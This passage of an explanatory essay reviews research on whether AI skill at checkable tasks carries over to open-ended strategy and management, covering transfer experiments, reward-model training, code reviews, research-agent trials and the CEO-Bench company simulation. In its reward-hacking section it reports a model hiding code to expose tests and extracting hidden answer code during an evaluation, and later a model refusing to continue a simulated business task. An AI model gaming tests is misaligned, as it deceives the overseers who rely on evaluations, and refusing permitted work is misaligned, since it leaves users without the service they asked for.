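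Felin also argues that systems trained on large populations learn what works on average, while a firm gains its advantage by being different. He cites research on venture capitalists who adopted machine-learning tools. They became better at choosing start-ups that resembled past successes, but less likely to back the unusual ones that became rare, huge successes. Another study he cites found that start-ups tended to do better when competition judges disagreed about them. These findings support his worry about averages, but the investors' tools made statistical predictions, and current language models can do much more.

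Csaszar replies that humans also learn only from the past. Karim Lakhani of Harvard Business School adds that most innovation recombines existing knowledge, and that even the Wright brothers built on 30 years of other people's research and failures. He thinks AI should be compared with human experts, who also make plenty of mistakes. Most scholars in 1633 didn't accept Galileo's theory either, and in one study of dental diagnosis from Lakhani's laboratory, experienced dentists had a false-negative rate of about 49%.

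Later results in mathematics count against Felin's broadest claim, which is roughly that a model trained on past texts cannot depart from the consensus. An OpenAI model did so when it disproved the unit distance conjecture, which most mathematicians believed. But mathematicians could check that proof, while nobody can check an unorthodox strategy in advance, and most such strategies fail. It is still unclear whether models can tell when a company should depart from the consensus.

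Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, argues that developers can improve a model's judgement with specialised training, but that they need examples whose right answers are known. Past marketing campaigns may supply them, but it isn't clear what a correct example would look like for a big decision that depends on innovation. Mari Sako of Oxford thinks the hardest step for AI is reaching a decision and carrying it out, because that takes professional judgement about the particular case. She also stresses that strategists must first decide what problem the company has, whereas exam candidates are given the problem. A company with falling sales might have a bad product, a bad price or a disappearing market, and solving the wrong problem won't help it.

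Aaron Chatterji, a panellist who was OpenAI's chief economist when the essays appeared but wrote as a professor at Duke University, expects AI to do many of a strategist's tasks. But he thinks it is more likely to complement strategists than to replace them, partly because a human will have to answer for the result. Another panellist, James Evans of the University of Chicago, reports that models trained by reinforcement learning to give correct answers develop an internal debate between different points of view, and debate more on harder problems. Good executive teams also keep disagreeing about substance. If Evans is right, training on checkable answers has already produced one habit that is useful in a boardroom, although making good decisions takes more than debate.

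### Practice that stays narrow

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks the main obstacle is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", as he told Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* in November 2025. He described a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel both expected the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks today's models are an extreme version of the first.

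He also suspects that AI companies, without quite meaning to, design training exercises around the tests they want their models to do well on at launch. Together with poor generalisation, that would explain why models score so well and still make basic mistakes, such as introducing a second bug while fixing the first, then bringing back the first while fixing the second.

One possible improvement is a value function, which estimates during a task whether things are going well. A chess player who loses a piece, for example, knows before the game ends that something went wrong. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, a model learns nothing until it gets a score, which may take thousands of steps. A value function could therefore help a great deal in jobs where results take years. But Sutskever thinks developers could achieve anything a value function offers without one, only more slowly,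 so he doesn't regard it as a cure for poor generalisation.

He suggests that emotions may play this role in people. He recalls reading about a man who lost his emotions after brain damage. The man was still articulate and did fine on tests and small puzzles, but he needed hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. One case recalled from memory is weak evidence about AI, but it shows that even a person can solve puzzles and still manage his own affairs badly.

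Karpathy reaches a similar forecast by looking at how models are trained. Wei has proposed what he calls verifier's law, which holds that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Karpathy expects checkable tasks to improve quickly, possibly beyond the level of top experts. He expects creative and strategic tasks to lag, along with those that combine real-world knowledge, context and common sense. For these, developers have to rely on imitation, or hope that skill spreads from the tasks they can check. Dubach, in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, illustrates the unevenness with models that are superb at code and mathematics but get confused about whether to walk 50 metres to a car wash. (The car has to come too.)

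Wei's law is about training on the task itself, so it doesn't cover how far skill spreads to tasks the model wasn't trained on. Amodei would answer Sutskever that a company can give one model 10,000 hours of practice in each of a thousand subjects, and that a student with that education might generalise well. The unit distance result supports Amodei's view a little, because a general-purpose model produced it. But if Sutskever is right, a model would need 10,000 hours of practice at leading a real company, and nobody has yet found a way to provide that.

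### Skills that spread within families

Skills may also carry over well only between similar kinds of work. A physics graduate can often learn to program within months, and a good editor may soon do decent work in marketing, but both may struggle for a year or more when they first manage people. If AI skills work the same way, a model that excels at mathematics would quickly pick up accounting and engineering but still be a poor manager. Developers would then have to train it on management, though perhaps on only one or two kinds, because learning to run a simulated shop would help it run a real department.

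Most of the evidence for such families of skills in humans is what employers notice about their staff. The Swedish data on chief executives fit the idea loosely, since noncognitive ability predicted who got the job better than cognitive ability did. But management may look like a separate family only because its feedback is slow and confusing, so everyone takes a long time to learn it. Software that can run a thousand simulated teams at once would have less trouble learning it, if the simulated employees behaved like real ones. A language model's skills may also group differently from a person's. It has learned from millions of written negotiations and apologies, which may help it handle people, but very little text records how a manager keeps a team's trust for a year.

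### What both camps accept

The November 2025 joint statement in Asterisk, by Narayanan, Kapoor and three of the people behind AI 2027, narrows the dispute. Both sides agreed that everything would change with "strong AGI", which they define as AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply. Until then, they expected AI to work mostly as a tool, without operating independently for long periods. That expectation may be the first part of the agreement to prove wrong, because the best systems already often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person more than a working day.

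They also agreed that AI might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. Yet none of them would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. A system can be better than people on average and still sometimes fail in ways no person would, for instance by claiming to have booked the flight when it hadn't. Such failures matter a great deal for a chief executive, because one absurd decision can lose a company more money than a hundred good ones earn.

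The AI 2027 team gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor expected humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. Even so, everyone who signed thought that current AI should not have autonomous control of technology companies or government decision-making. The AI 2027 team would consider handing over important decisions later, if developers can rigorously show that the systems are safe. The signatories agreed about what people should do, but executives and officials may do something else.

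Four disagreements remain on which evidence can bear.

| Disagreement | If skill carries over | If it doesn't, or not soon |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer from training | Extra training on mathematics and code also improves a model's business and policy decisions | The gains stay close to the kind of task the model practised |
| Sustained management | AI agents run an organisation for months, learn how it works and recover from mistakes | They lose track of goals or repeat mistakes that a competent manager would correct |
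| Headroom in judgement and persuasion | AI clearly beats trained teams with simple tools, and persuades people to do things that cost them something | AI levels off at about the standard of those teams |
| Handing over authority | Boards and officials let AI make important decisions, or approve its advice almost automatically | Law, liability and distrust keep people in charge even where AI would do better |

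Strong transfer from checkable tasks to other work would count heavily against Sutskever's view but would hardly weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's, since they expect capable models anyway. A large AI lead in forecasting would weaken their view more, because their belief that people can control AI depends partly on AI not being much more capable than humans who use it themselves. Felin would probably change his mind only if an AI proposed strategies that most experts rejected and that then succeeded, which could take years to observe.

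## Does skill at checkable tasks carry over to open-ended ones?

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, trained copies of one small model in different ways to test whether mathematics itself improves other skills. Practice on mathematics problems made the model much better at answering ordinary requests, though practice on such requests helped considerably more. The reverse effect was stronger, since practice on ordinary requests improved the model's mathematics almost as much as practice on mathematics did.

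### One model, several kinds of training

Yin and colleagues worked mainly with Qwen3-4B-Base, a small Alibaba model trained to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant. They trained each copy with reinforcement learning, going through 5,000 prompts 15 times with the same algorithm and settings. A run took about three hours on eight graphics processors. The runs differed only in where the prompts came from, what scored the answers, and a longer length limit for some prompts.

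The prompts came from three pools. The mathematics pool contained competition problems. The web pool contained questions with known answers, mostly in science and engineering but with some in business, economics and history. The chat pool contained open-ended requests, such as one from a teacher who wanted help with a science project and one from someone looking for affordable accommodation in Hong Kong. About 10% of the chat prompts were about business and finance, and only 4.4% were about mathematics or statistics.

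There were also three kinds of scoring. For mathematics, a program gave 1 point if the final answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. For web questions, a small language model compared the final answer with the known one, and took off half a point if it couldn't find a final answer. The third scorer was a reward model trained on human preferences, which scored the whole reply without being given a correct answer. Yin and colleagues used it on the chat prompts. They also used it on the mathematics and web prompts, to separate the effect of the questions from the effect of the scoring.

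They then gave every copy the same tests. MATH500 has 500 competition math problems, and HumanEval has short programming exercises. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard have open-ended requests, and a larger language model judges whether each reply is better than one from an older version of GPT-4. A model's score on either of these two is roughly the percentage of comparisons it wins, with AlpacaEval 2's score adjusted so that replies don't win just by being longer.

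| Prompts | Scored by | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Program | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Web | Answer-checking model | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
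| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The choice of training hardly affected the model's MATH500 score but greatly affected its AlpacaEval score, where the prompts had more effect than the scorer. When Yin and colleagues kept the mathematics problems but replaced the program with the reward model, the AlpacaEval score rose by only 4.4 points. The same change on web questions added 12.7 points. Correct solutions to a competition problem are much alike, so a model can learn little from a reward model's scores on them.

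More practice on checkable questions didn't close the gap. General-Reasoner-4B, which another team trained on 46 times as many web questions, scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval, about the same as the mathematics run. The mathematics run scored 27.2 after five passes through its problems and gained less than 3 points over the next ten, while the chat run rose from 42.4 to 61.2 over the same ten passes.

### How much carried over

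A transfer ratio puts these results on one scale. It divides the gain from training on something else by the gain from training on the target kind of task:

$$T = \frac{S_{\text{other}} - S_0}{S_{\text{target}} - S_0}$$

Here $S_0$ is the starting model's score on the target test, $S_{\text{other}}$ is its score after training on a different kind of task, and $S_{\text{target}}$ is its score after training on the target kind. A ratio of 0 means nothing carried over, and a ratio of 1 means the other training worked as well as training on the target kind.

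On AlpacaEval, mathematics training raised the score from 4.3 to 29.9, and chat training raised it from 4.3 to 61.2, so mathematics training produced about 45% of the gain from chat training. On Arena-Hard, it produced about 71% of the gain (37.7 points compared with 52.9). In the other direction, chat training produced about 93% of the gain from mathematics training on MATH500 (7.6 points compared with 8.2).

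The 93% figure is imprecise. When Yin and colleagues repeated one of their runs with a different random seed, most scores changed by up to 2 points, which is large relative to a gain of 8. Chat training was also less effective on harder problems. It kept only about 61% of the gain on three years of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, although that figure is based on just 90 problems.

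Yin and colleagues repeated parts of the experiment on a larger Qwen model and on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta.

| Starting model | Mathematics training, on AlpacaEval 2 | Mathematics training, on Arena-Hard | Chat training, on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45% | 71% | 93% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 43% | 59% | 90% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17% | 6% | 113% |

The Llama result weakens the case that training on mathematics will produce good advisers. Unlike the two Qwen models, Llama had already been trained as an assistant. Before mathematics training, about a quarter of the smaller Qwen model's Arena-Hard replies ran on until they hit the length limit. Afterward, only 3% did. Some of what carried over may therefore have been learning to answer the question and then stop, which almost any training would teach. Llama could already do that, and mathematics training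 did very little else for its conversation. Today's leading models have also been trained as assistants, so the Qwen ratios probably overstate how much more mathematics training would help them.

Another possible explanation is that Llama gained hardly any new skill to carry over, since mathematics training raised its MATH500 score by only 3.2 points. That small gain is also why the 113% means little. A better test would use a model that was already a good assistant but still had a lot of mathematics to learn.

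### Why chat helps mathematics more than the reverse

Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model has learned something about what is correct. People usually prefer right answers to wrong ones, so a reward model that imitates their preferences will tend to reward sound reasoning too. A program that checks only the final number gives no credit for a clear explanation or for working out what the person asking wanted.

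The starting model also seems to have known most of the mathematics already. Training on 1,000 chat prompts raised its MATH500 score from 71.6 to 76.4, and its HumanEval score had reached its maximum by then. Because the mathematics improved so quickly without being taught, the training probably brought out what the model had learned from text. Its conversational ability took longer to train. The AlpacaEval score was 34.8 after training on 1,000 chat prompts, 46.4 with 3,000 and 61.2 with 5,000, with no sign of levelling off.

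So training on 1,000 chat prompts improved conversation more than training on 5,000 mathematics problems, and it took a quarter of the training steps. This fits Toner's guess that small collections of examples could teach much of what doesn't carry over from checkable tasks. Developers can also train on both. When Yin and colleagues trained a model on mathematics and then on chat, it scored 83.2 on MATH500 and 80.3 on Arena-Hard, higher on both than the models trained on only one. Its AlpacaEval score of 48.8, however, was lower than that of the model trained only on chat.

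It is hard to find an equivalent of those 1,000 chat prompts for leadership. People can read a reply about hotels in Hong Kong and say whether they like it, but they can't tell whether a plan to buy a competitor will work just by reading it.

The study has other limits. Its models are tiny by current standards and answered without the long private reasoning that leading models use, and it tested only single replies, not tasks with many steps. To check the judge, Yin and colleagues had a second model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, mark three of the runs again. It gave much lower scores, with the chat-trained model getting 21.9 on AlpacaEval instead of 61.2, but that was still well ahead of the mathematics-trained model's 8.9.

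The judges could share some preferences with the reward model, since all of them are language models that estimate what people would like. If so, part of the chat-trained model's lead comes from learning those preferences, and the true transfer ratio is higher than 45%. But starting from a raw model biases the measured ratio upward. None of these figures, including the 45%, is an estimate of how much mathematical skill would carry over to running a company.

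### Making open-ended work checkable

Developers can also try to turn open-ended work into something a program can score. One approach compares each answer with a good one written in advance. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, a study from the Chinese company Huawei, do it like this:

1. A language model reads a question and a good reference answer, and lists the key points that any answer should cover.
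2. For each key point, it picks out keywords of one or two words from the reference. These make up about 15% of the text.
3. It also writes short programs that check style, such as whether the answer is about the right length and uses headings where the reference does.
4. During training, a program looks for the keywords in each new answer and measures how far they appear in the same order as in the reference.
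5. The reward is the average of the keyword score and the style score.

The keyword score for a key point is the length of the longest sequence of keywords that appears in the same order in the model's answer and the reference answer, divided by the length of the longer keyword list. Suppose a reference answer about a price rise uses the keywords *churn, contracts, discount, churn*, and the model's answer uses *churn, discount, churn*. The longest shared sequence has three keywords and the longer list has four, so the score is 0.75. If there are several reference answers, the program uses the best match for each key point.

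Jiang and colleagues compared training with a rubric to other kinds of training on Qwen2.5-3B-Base, another small model. Its average score on five open-ended tests was 9.6 before training, 28.3 after training with a rubric, 28.8 with an ordinary reward model, and 31.1 with the reference method. The rubric might have done better with a stronger judge than GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old OpenAI model, but in this test it had no advantage over a reward model.

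Simple imitation did surprisingly well. A copy of the model trained to reproduce 10,000 good answers, without reinforcement learning, scored 26.7. A copy trained on 100,000 scored 30.5, only 0.6 points below the reference method, which used 10,000. But imitating 100,000 answers damaged the model's general knowledge, cutting its score on a broad exam from 66.8 to 60.4, while the reference method raised that score slightly. Still, any method that showed the model what a good answer looks like achieved most of the gain in open-ended writing.

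Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), at the Chinese company Baidu, turn open-ended requests into multiple-choice questions with checkable answers in *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*. They train a model to judge replies, hoping that it will then write better ones. Each request in their data comes with two replies, one of which a judge preferred. A program shuffles the two and labels them A and B. The model reasons about which is better and gives a letter, earning 1 point if it picks the preferred reply and 0 if it doesn't.

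At first this made the model's own replies far too short, presumably because it needed only a letter to earn the reward. Zhang and colleagues fixed this by mixing in a small amount of ordinary reward-model training. A 14-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason step by step then averaged 40.76 on seven open-ended tests, 3.29 points higher than with reward-model training alone (37.47). Almost half of that gain came from one test, AlpacaEval. When the two methods used the same requests, the gain was 1.75 points. On a model without reasoning training, it was only 0.50.

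These gains are modest, but they support the optimists on one point. Training models on a checkable task, choosing the better of two replies, improved their writing, which isn't checkable. The improvement was larger in models that had already learned to reason. To test whether the extra preference data could explain the improvement, Zhang and colleagues trained another copy directly on the same pairs of replies, and it reached only 33.77.

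### Learning to please the grader

All these methods are open to reward hacking. If a rubric gives 2 points for discussing risks, answers that happen to include a paragraph on risks early in training earn the points and become more likely. Soon every answer has such a paragraph, even where the risks are trivial, and the advice is no better. A model trained by the reference method could put the right keywords in the right order and connect them with bad arguments. Zhang and colleagues list reward hacking among the main drawbacks of reward models.

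Length is the most familiar example. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, the chat-trained model's typical AlpacaEval reply was about two-thirds longer than the mathematics-trained model's. The extra length explains little of the chat-trained model's lead, because that model still led on Arena-Hard, 77.0 to 62.8, after a correction for length and formatting.

AI models can cheat on automatic tests too. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, it sometimes hid code in its early submissions to reveal the tests it would face, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. A programmer can catch this by reading the logs, but a board reading a confident strategy paper has no similar record to check whether the confidence is justified.

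Felin's worry that AI learns conventional thinking also applies to these methods. Jiang and colleagues used reference answers written by GPT-4o-mini, and Zhang and colleagues used an answer key based on what earlier judges preferred. Both methods would give a low score to a plan that would have worked but that most people would reject. Good conventional advice would still be very useful to most companies.

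### Finished work that people have to accept

Software is checked by both automatic tests and human reviewers, so it can show how far passing a check differs from doing good work. METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 model, on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. On average it passed the tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then read 15 of its submissions, and none was good enough for the project to adopt as it stood. Even the four that passed all the tests lacked adequate tests of their own, and three of them lacked proper documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each of those four. The original tasks had taken people about 1.3 hours, so the agent had saved some work, but less than passing the tests would suggest.

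That model is long out of date, and METR's own staff did the judging. In March, METR (2026) published a larger comparison. Four maintainers of three well-known projects reviewed 296 submissions from five models, the newest from September 2025, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that the same projects had already adopted. After METR adjusted for this strictness, it found that they would still have rejected about half of the AI submissions that passed the automatic tests. Some had poor style, some broke other parts of the program, and some didn't fix the problem.

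METR doesn't treat this as a limit on the models' abilities. The models had one attempt, whereas human programmers revise their work after a reviewer complains, and better instructions might have prevented many of the faults. The later Claude models also improved mainly in the quality of their code, which the tests don't measure, so the models got better at work that only a person could judge as well as at work that a program could check. Progress may have been slower on the maintainers' standard than on the automatic one, but the difference shrank and was no longer statistically significant when METR counted only the models that were the best of their time.

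Research is harder to grade as pass or fail than code is. On AI research tasks with a fixed score, such as training a small language model quickly, agents have beaten human experts. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could also handle research questions without a fixed score. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One was about how to control the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's data no longer resembles what it was trained on. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and access to rented graphics processors. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results.

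The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only for things like passwords, a bug in the harness (the software around the model) and a deadline extension. This surprised the team, because nine of the 11 collaborators who had made a prediction beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

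The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Both agents had begun with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own, but dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak experiments. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half their budget unused. They also asked other AI systems to review their drafts. These systems pointed out many of the faults that the authors later found, but the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing their approach.

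The agents failed in ways a board would recognise in a bad manager. They misjudged their time and money and when their work was good enough, stayed with a failing plan, and took criticism without acting on it. They still did the technical work well, which is strong evidence that an AI system can be good at technical work and bad at managing it.

This evidence comes from only two papers, though. The markers knew that an AI had written the work, and they had spent months on their own answers to the same questions. Narayanan and Kapoor helped run the study, and its result agrees with their published views. On the other hand, Kirgis and colleagues released the reviews for others to check, and a repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in different software went wrong in nearly all the same ways. Developers have since released stronger models than the two used here, and the team plans to test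 some of them.

The AI reviews may matter more in the long run than the rejections. If a model can recognise bad research more reliably than it can produce good research, developers can use its verdicts as a training signal, as they already do with rubrics. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so nobody knows whether the agents' own reviewer, which never recommended acceptance, can tell good work from bad or just rejects everything.

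### Scores on professional tasks

Two papers are too few to show a trend, so larger collections of professional work are useful here. *READY or Not* (2026) describes a shift from exams, which score isolated answers, to tests of whether an agent can do a job's work. OpenAI's GDPval and *Agents' Last Exam* are both tests of the second kind. More than 250 industry experts helped build *Agents' Last Exam*, which covers 55 fields of work done at a computer.

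The agents tested in the paper *Agents' Last Exam* (June 2026) fully completed less than 1% of the hardest tasks on average. Snorkel AI, which helped fund the test, publishes a leaderboard on its page *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*. By late November, the leaderboard showed that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had completed 45.9% of the tasks, Kimi 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 had each completed 43.4%, and GPT-6 Astra had completed 42.6%.

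The rise from 1% to 46% in five months overstates how much AI systems improved, because the first figure is an average over many agents on the hardest tasks and the second is the best agent's result on 122 public tasks in a later version. On that later version, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed 30.3% and its newer GPT-6 Astra completed 42.6%, which is a fairer comparison and still shows fast progress. With partial credit, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 77.4%, so it often got most of a task right and some of it wrong. An employer would need someone who knows the work to spend time finding the errors.

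A program marks every task in *Agents' Last Exam* against a hidden answer. The published examples include turning a company's annual report into a structured table, pricing financial options and calculating legal fees from a billing record. This is real professional work that takes many steps. High scores show that AI is extending its skill from short checkable tasks to long ones. They are much weaker evidence of skill at open-ended work, such as deciding whether a company should be in its current business at all. Even CEO-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated company, comes closer to testing that kind of decision.

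Other tests put more weight on keeping track of a messy situation. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), an agent has to carry information between several programs and older records to complete a task. Claude Opus 5 has the best result that Snorkel AI lists, completing 44.3% of 108 such tasks. On the company's other leaderboards, the best agents completed 46.0% of legal tasks, 30.5% of insurance underwriting tasks that required decisions based on incomplete evidence, and 15.8% of spreadsheet financial models.

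These scores are weak evidence of how well AI skill has spread from code to other fields such as law, insurance and finance, whether they are low, as in finance, or high, as in law. The people who build a test decide how hard to make it, and they usually aim for tasks that current models fail. Scores therefore vary widely even within software. The best score was 64.8% on one software test but only 16.6% on another, which asks for changes across several files of a program. That lower score is about the same as the one for the spreadsheets.

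## How AI agents do at running simulated companies

Researchers can test an AI manager on a simulated company without waiting years for results or risking real money. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) tested AI agents on running a software company for 500 simulated days. In the revised results from July 2026, the best agent turned $1 million into $12.6 million, while a fixed set of rules that used no AI reached $15.8 million. Only three models finished any run with more money than they started with.

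### A company whose customers are hard to read

The company, NovaMind, sells subscriptions to AI software. It starts with $1 million and no customers. Each simulated week, the agent can take any number of actions before moving the clock forward. It has 34 tools, which set prices and usage limits, buy advertising, pay for research and customer support, add computing capacity and negotiate with corporate buyers. It can also search a database of orders, payments, cancellations and complaints. The score is the cash left on the last day. If cash drops below zero, the company is bankrupt and the run ends.

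The agent never sees what its customers want and has to infer it from who cancels, who asks for support and who complains on a simulated social network. The customers fall into 26 groups, some of which the agent can discover only by paying for market research. Each customer has a budget and a minimum standard of quality, which rises with the price, and subscribes only if one of the plans meets both. A week of outages can lead to cancellations long afterwards, because customers remember it.

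Meanwhile, the economy grows and shrinks, and the agent sees the data late. Occasionally a competitor improves its product, and NovaMind's customers start to expect more. The competitor can also copy the agent's work, which raises customers' expectations by 20% to 50% of the improvement the agent has built up in its own product. Improvements for a single group of customers are harder to copy than improvements to the whole product.

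### Where an advertising budget goes

Advertising is a good example of how the delays work. The number of potential customers who turn up from one group on an average day is, in simplified form,

$$\lambda = M\left(\sum_c \frac{x_c L_c}{x_{\text{ad}}} + \text{referrals}\right)$$

Here $x_c$ is the daily spending on advertising channel $c$, and $L_c$ is how many potential customers that channel brings in for a standard amount of spending, $x_{\text{ad}}$. $M$ is the product of factors for the company's reputation, how much of the market is left, the season, the state of the economy and a few other conditions. The agent doesn't know $M$ or the value of $L_c$ for any of the five channels.

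Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the agent spends $600 a day on a channel that brings in 2 potential customers per $100, and that $M$ is 1. About 12 potential customers arrive on an average day, but the daily number is random and often differs from 12 by three or four. If the company's reputation then falls by 10%, the average drops to 10.8. To be confident by the usual statistical standards that anything had changed, the agent would need about four months of daily figures from before the fall and four from after it, which together make up half the simulation.

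Suppose half of these people subscribe at $25 a month. Each new subscriber has cost $100 in advertising, so if nobody cancels, the company recovers that money after four monthly payments, ignoring the cost of serving them. If 10% of subscribers cancel each month, it takes five payments, and if 25% cancel, the company never quite recovers the money. The agent has to set the advertising budget before it knows the cancellation rate, which depends partly on the budget because a successful campaign can overload the servers, lowering quality and making people cancel. Angry customers then damage the reputation that all later advertising relies on.

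In Claude Fable 5's best run, cash fell from $1 million to about $626,000 by day 30 as the model spent on advertising, development and capacity, and only later grew to $12.6 million. A manager who judged the plan by the bank balance after a month would have abandoned it. In the June tests, Claude Opus 4.7 mostly responded to setbacks by cutting spending. It avoided bankruptcy in all three runs, but its best run ended with only $390,000.

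### Why the results changed

Chen and colleagues' first results, published in June 2026, looked much better for AI. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital in a 500-day startup* reported that three models had beaten the fixed rule, but none did in the July revision.

| Best run | June | July |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule, no language model | $15.8M | $15.8M |
| Claude Fable 5 | $47.2M | $12.6M |
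| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | $11.3M |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $27.8M | $2.4M |
| GPT-5.5 | $21.3M | – |

Luck could explain some of the drop. In June, Opus 4.8 finished only one of its three runs with more than $1 million, so another three runs could easily have gone much worse. But Fable 5's best result also fell by nearly three-quarters, while the rule's stayed the same. This suggests, though only by inference from the results, a change that affected only the agents. The rule never does market research, negotiates with corporate buyers, offers discounts or posts on social media. If the revision made any of these less profitable, or if Chen and colleagues ran the agents differently, the agents' results would fall and the rule's would not. Whatever the cause, such a large change is a good reason not to rely on the exact dollar figures.

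Looking only at each model's best run also makes erratic models look better than they are. In June, GPT-5.5 made $21.3 million once and went bankrupt twice, for an average of about $7 million. Opus 4.8 never went bankrupt, but its average was at most about $10 million. So on average, both did worse than the fixed rule even in June. Among the ten models in the first version of the paper, about two-thirds of all runs ended in bankruptcy, and five models went bankrupt every time. Grok 4.20 went bankrupt fastest, never lasting beyond day 37. Several of the ten were small or cheap models that would be unlikely choices for the job, so the bankruptcy rate is weak evidence of how the best AI would do.

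One of the three runs behind Fable 5's June results stopped because the model refused to continue. In the other two, Chen and colleagues note, Opus 4.8 sometimes took over when Fable 5 refused a request. The $47.2 million therefore reflects both models' decisions, and Fable 5 alone might have done better or worse. Although a refusal isn't a business mistake, it would leave a real company without a manager partway through the year.

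### How good is the fixed rule?

Under this very simple rule, the company sets three prices on the first day ($12, $25 and $55) and sells to one group of customers. It spends $6,000 a day on improving the product for them and, from day 20, $750 a day on advertising to them. It adds or removes computing capacity as usage changes, and it stops optional spending if cash falls to $100,000.

This rule's win over the leading AI models is weaker evidence against them than it seems, because the rule had advantages the agents lacked. Chen and colleagues chose it by running 24 combinations of prices, customers and budgets through the whole simulation and keeping the most profitable. They used the same random seed, the number that sets the simulator's chance events, as they did for the agents. The rule also advertised on the best channel from the start, because its designers took the answer from the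 simulator's table. Each agent had to find the best channel for itself and had three attempts. It would be fairer to give the agents 24 practice runs too, or to test the rule in a market its designers hadn't seen.

Even so, the result counts against the agents. The winning plan was to pick one group of customers and keep improving the product for them. A sensible manager might have tried that without any rehearsal. The agents also missed things they could have learned from the database. In June, most models put less than 20% of their advertising for each group into the best of the five channels, a smaller share than they would have averaged by choosing channels at random.

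The comparison includes no human player, so it can't show whether an experienced chief executive would beat the agents, or even the rule. The only other point of comparison is Chen and colleagues' estimate that a company could finish with about $2.2 billion, nearly 200 times what the best agent made in July. They reached it by adding up what all 26 groups could pay, subtracting the costs, and taking off about half for delays and lost customers.

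But the plan behind this estimate starts every research project on day 1, which would cost $9.2 million, and the company has only $1 million. The plan also spends $40,000 a day on general development, which alone would use up the starting cash in 25 days. Chen and colleagues call the estimate a rough measure of headroom, not a strategy anyone has carried out. It shows that the simulator has room for much higher scores, but it is a poor guide to what a brilliant manager could achieve.

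### What went wrong for the agents

The length of the simulation is only part of the difficulty. When Chen and colleagues cut it to 50 days for the June paper and told the agents to maximise their cash over that period, only GPT-5.5 made a profit. Investments had little time to pay off, and an agent that did very little should have kept most of its money, so most of the agents apparently failed to fit their spending to the deadline. Competition mattered more than length, as the game became much easier when Chen and colleagues removed the competitor. Much of the problem therefore seems to have been that strategies stopped working as the market changed.

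The harness also made a large difference. Chen and colleagues built a very simple one, which clears the agent's history at the start of each simulated week and keeps only its instructions and a file of its own notes. When they ran the same models in Claude Code and Codex, the programming tools that Anthropic and OpenAI sell, the agents acted less often and made less money. Chen and colleagues suspect that the tools' built-in instructions, which are written for software engineering, caused this. If so, a harness written for running a business could probably raise the scores without a better model, and the current scores are closer to a lower limit on what these models can do than to a measure of their judgement. Developers have also released stronger models since July.

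The agents' notes and programs offer some clues about what the better ones did differently. On day 77 of its best June run, Opus 4.8 wrote its own small simulation of the company to forecast cash under several scenarios. Its forecasts for six months later ranged from about $9 million in cash in the middle case to more than $8 million of debt in the worst. GPT-5.5 searched its records of failed negotiations to work out what prices corporate buyers would accept. Both agents used programming skills to manage. Skill at checkable work can therefore help with an open-ended role even if the model's judgement doesn't improve, because a manager who programs well can turn some questions of judgement into calculations.

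Opus 4.8's program could calculate what would happen if 6% of customers left each month, but the agent still had to decide how likely that was and what to do about it. Models that write excellent software still lost to a rule that would fit on an index card, which suggests that those decisions mattered a lot.

Chen and colleagues also tried to measure which skills mattered. The most successful models forecast their cash four weeks ahead more accurately, noticed the competitor sooner and planned more. The forecasting measure is convincing because it compares a prediction with a result. The other two are crude. Chen and colleagues measured noticing by how soon the word "competitor" appeared in an agent's files, and planning by how often the agent wrote the word "if". A model could write "if" constantly and still plan badly. Since the best models are better at most things, almost any skill would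 appear to lead to success.

### The vending machine

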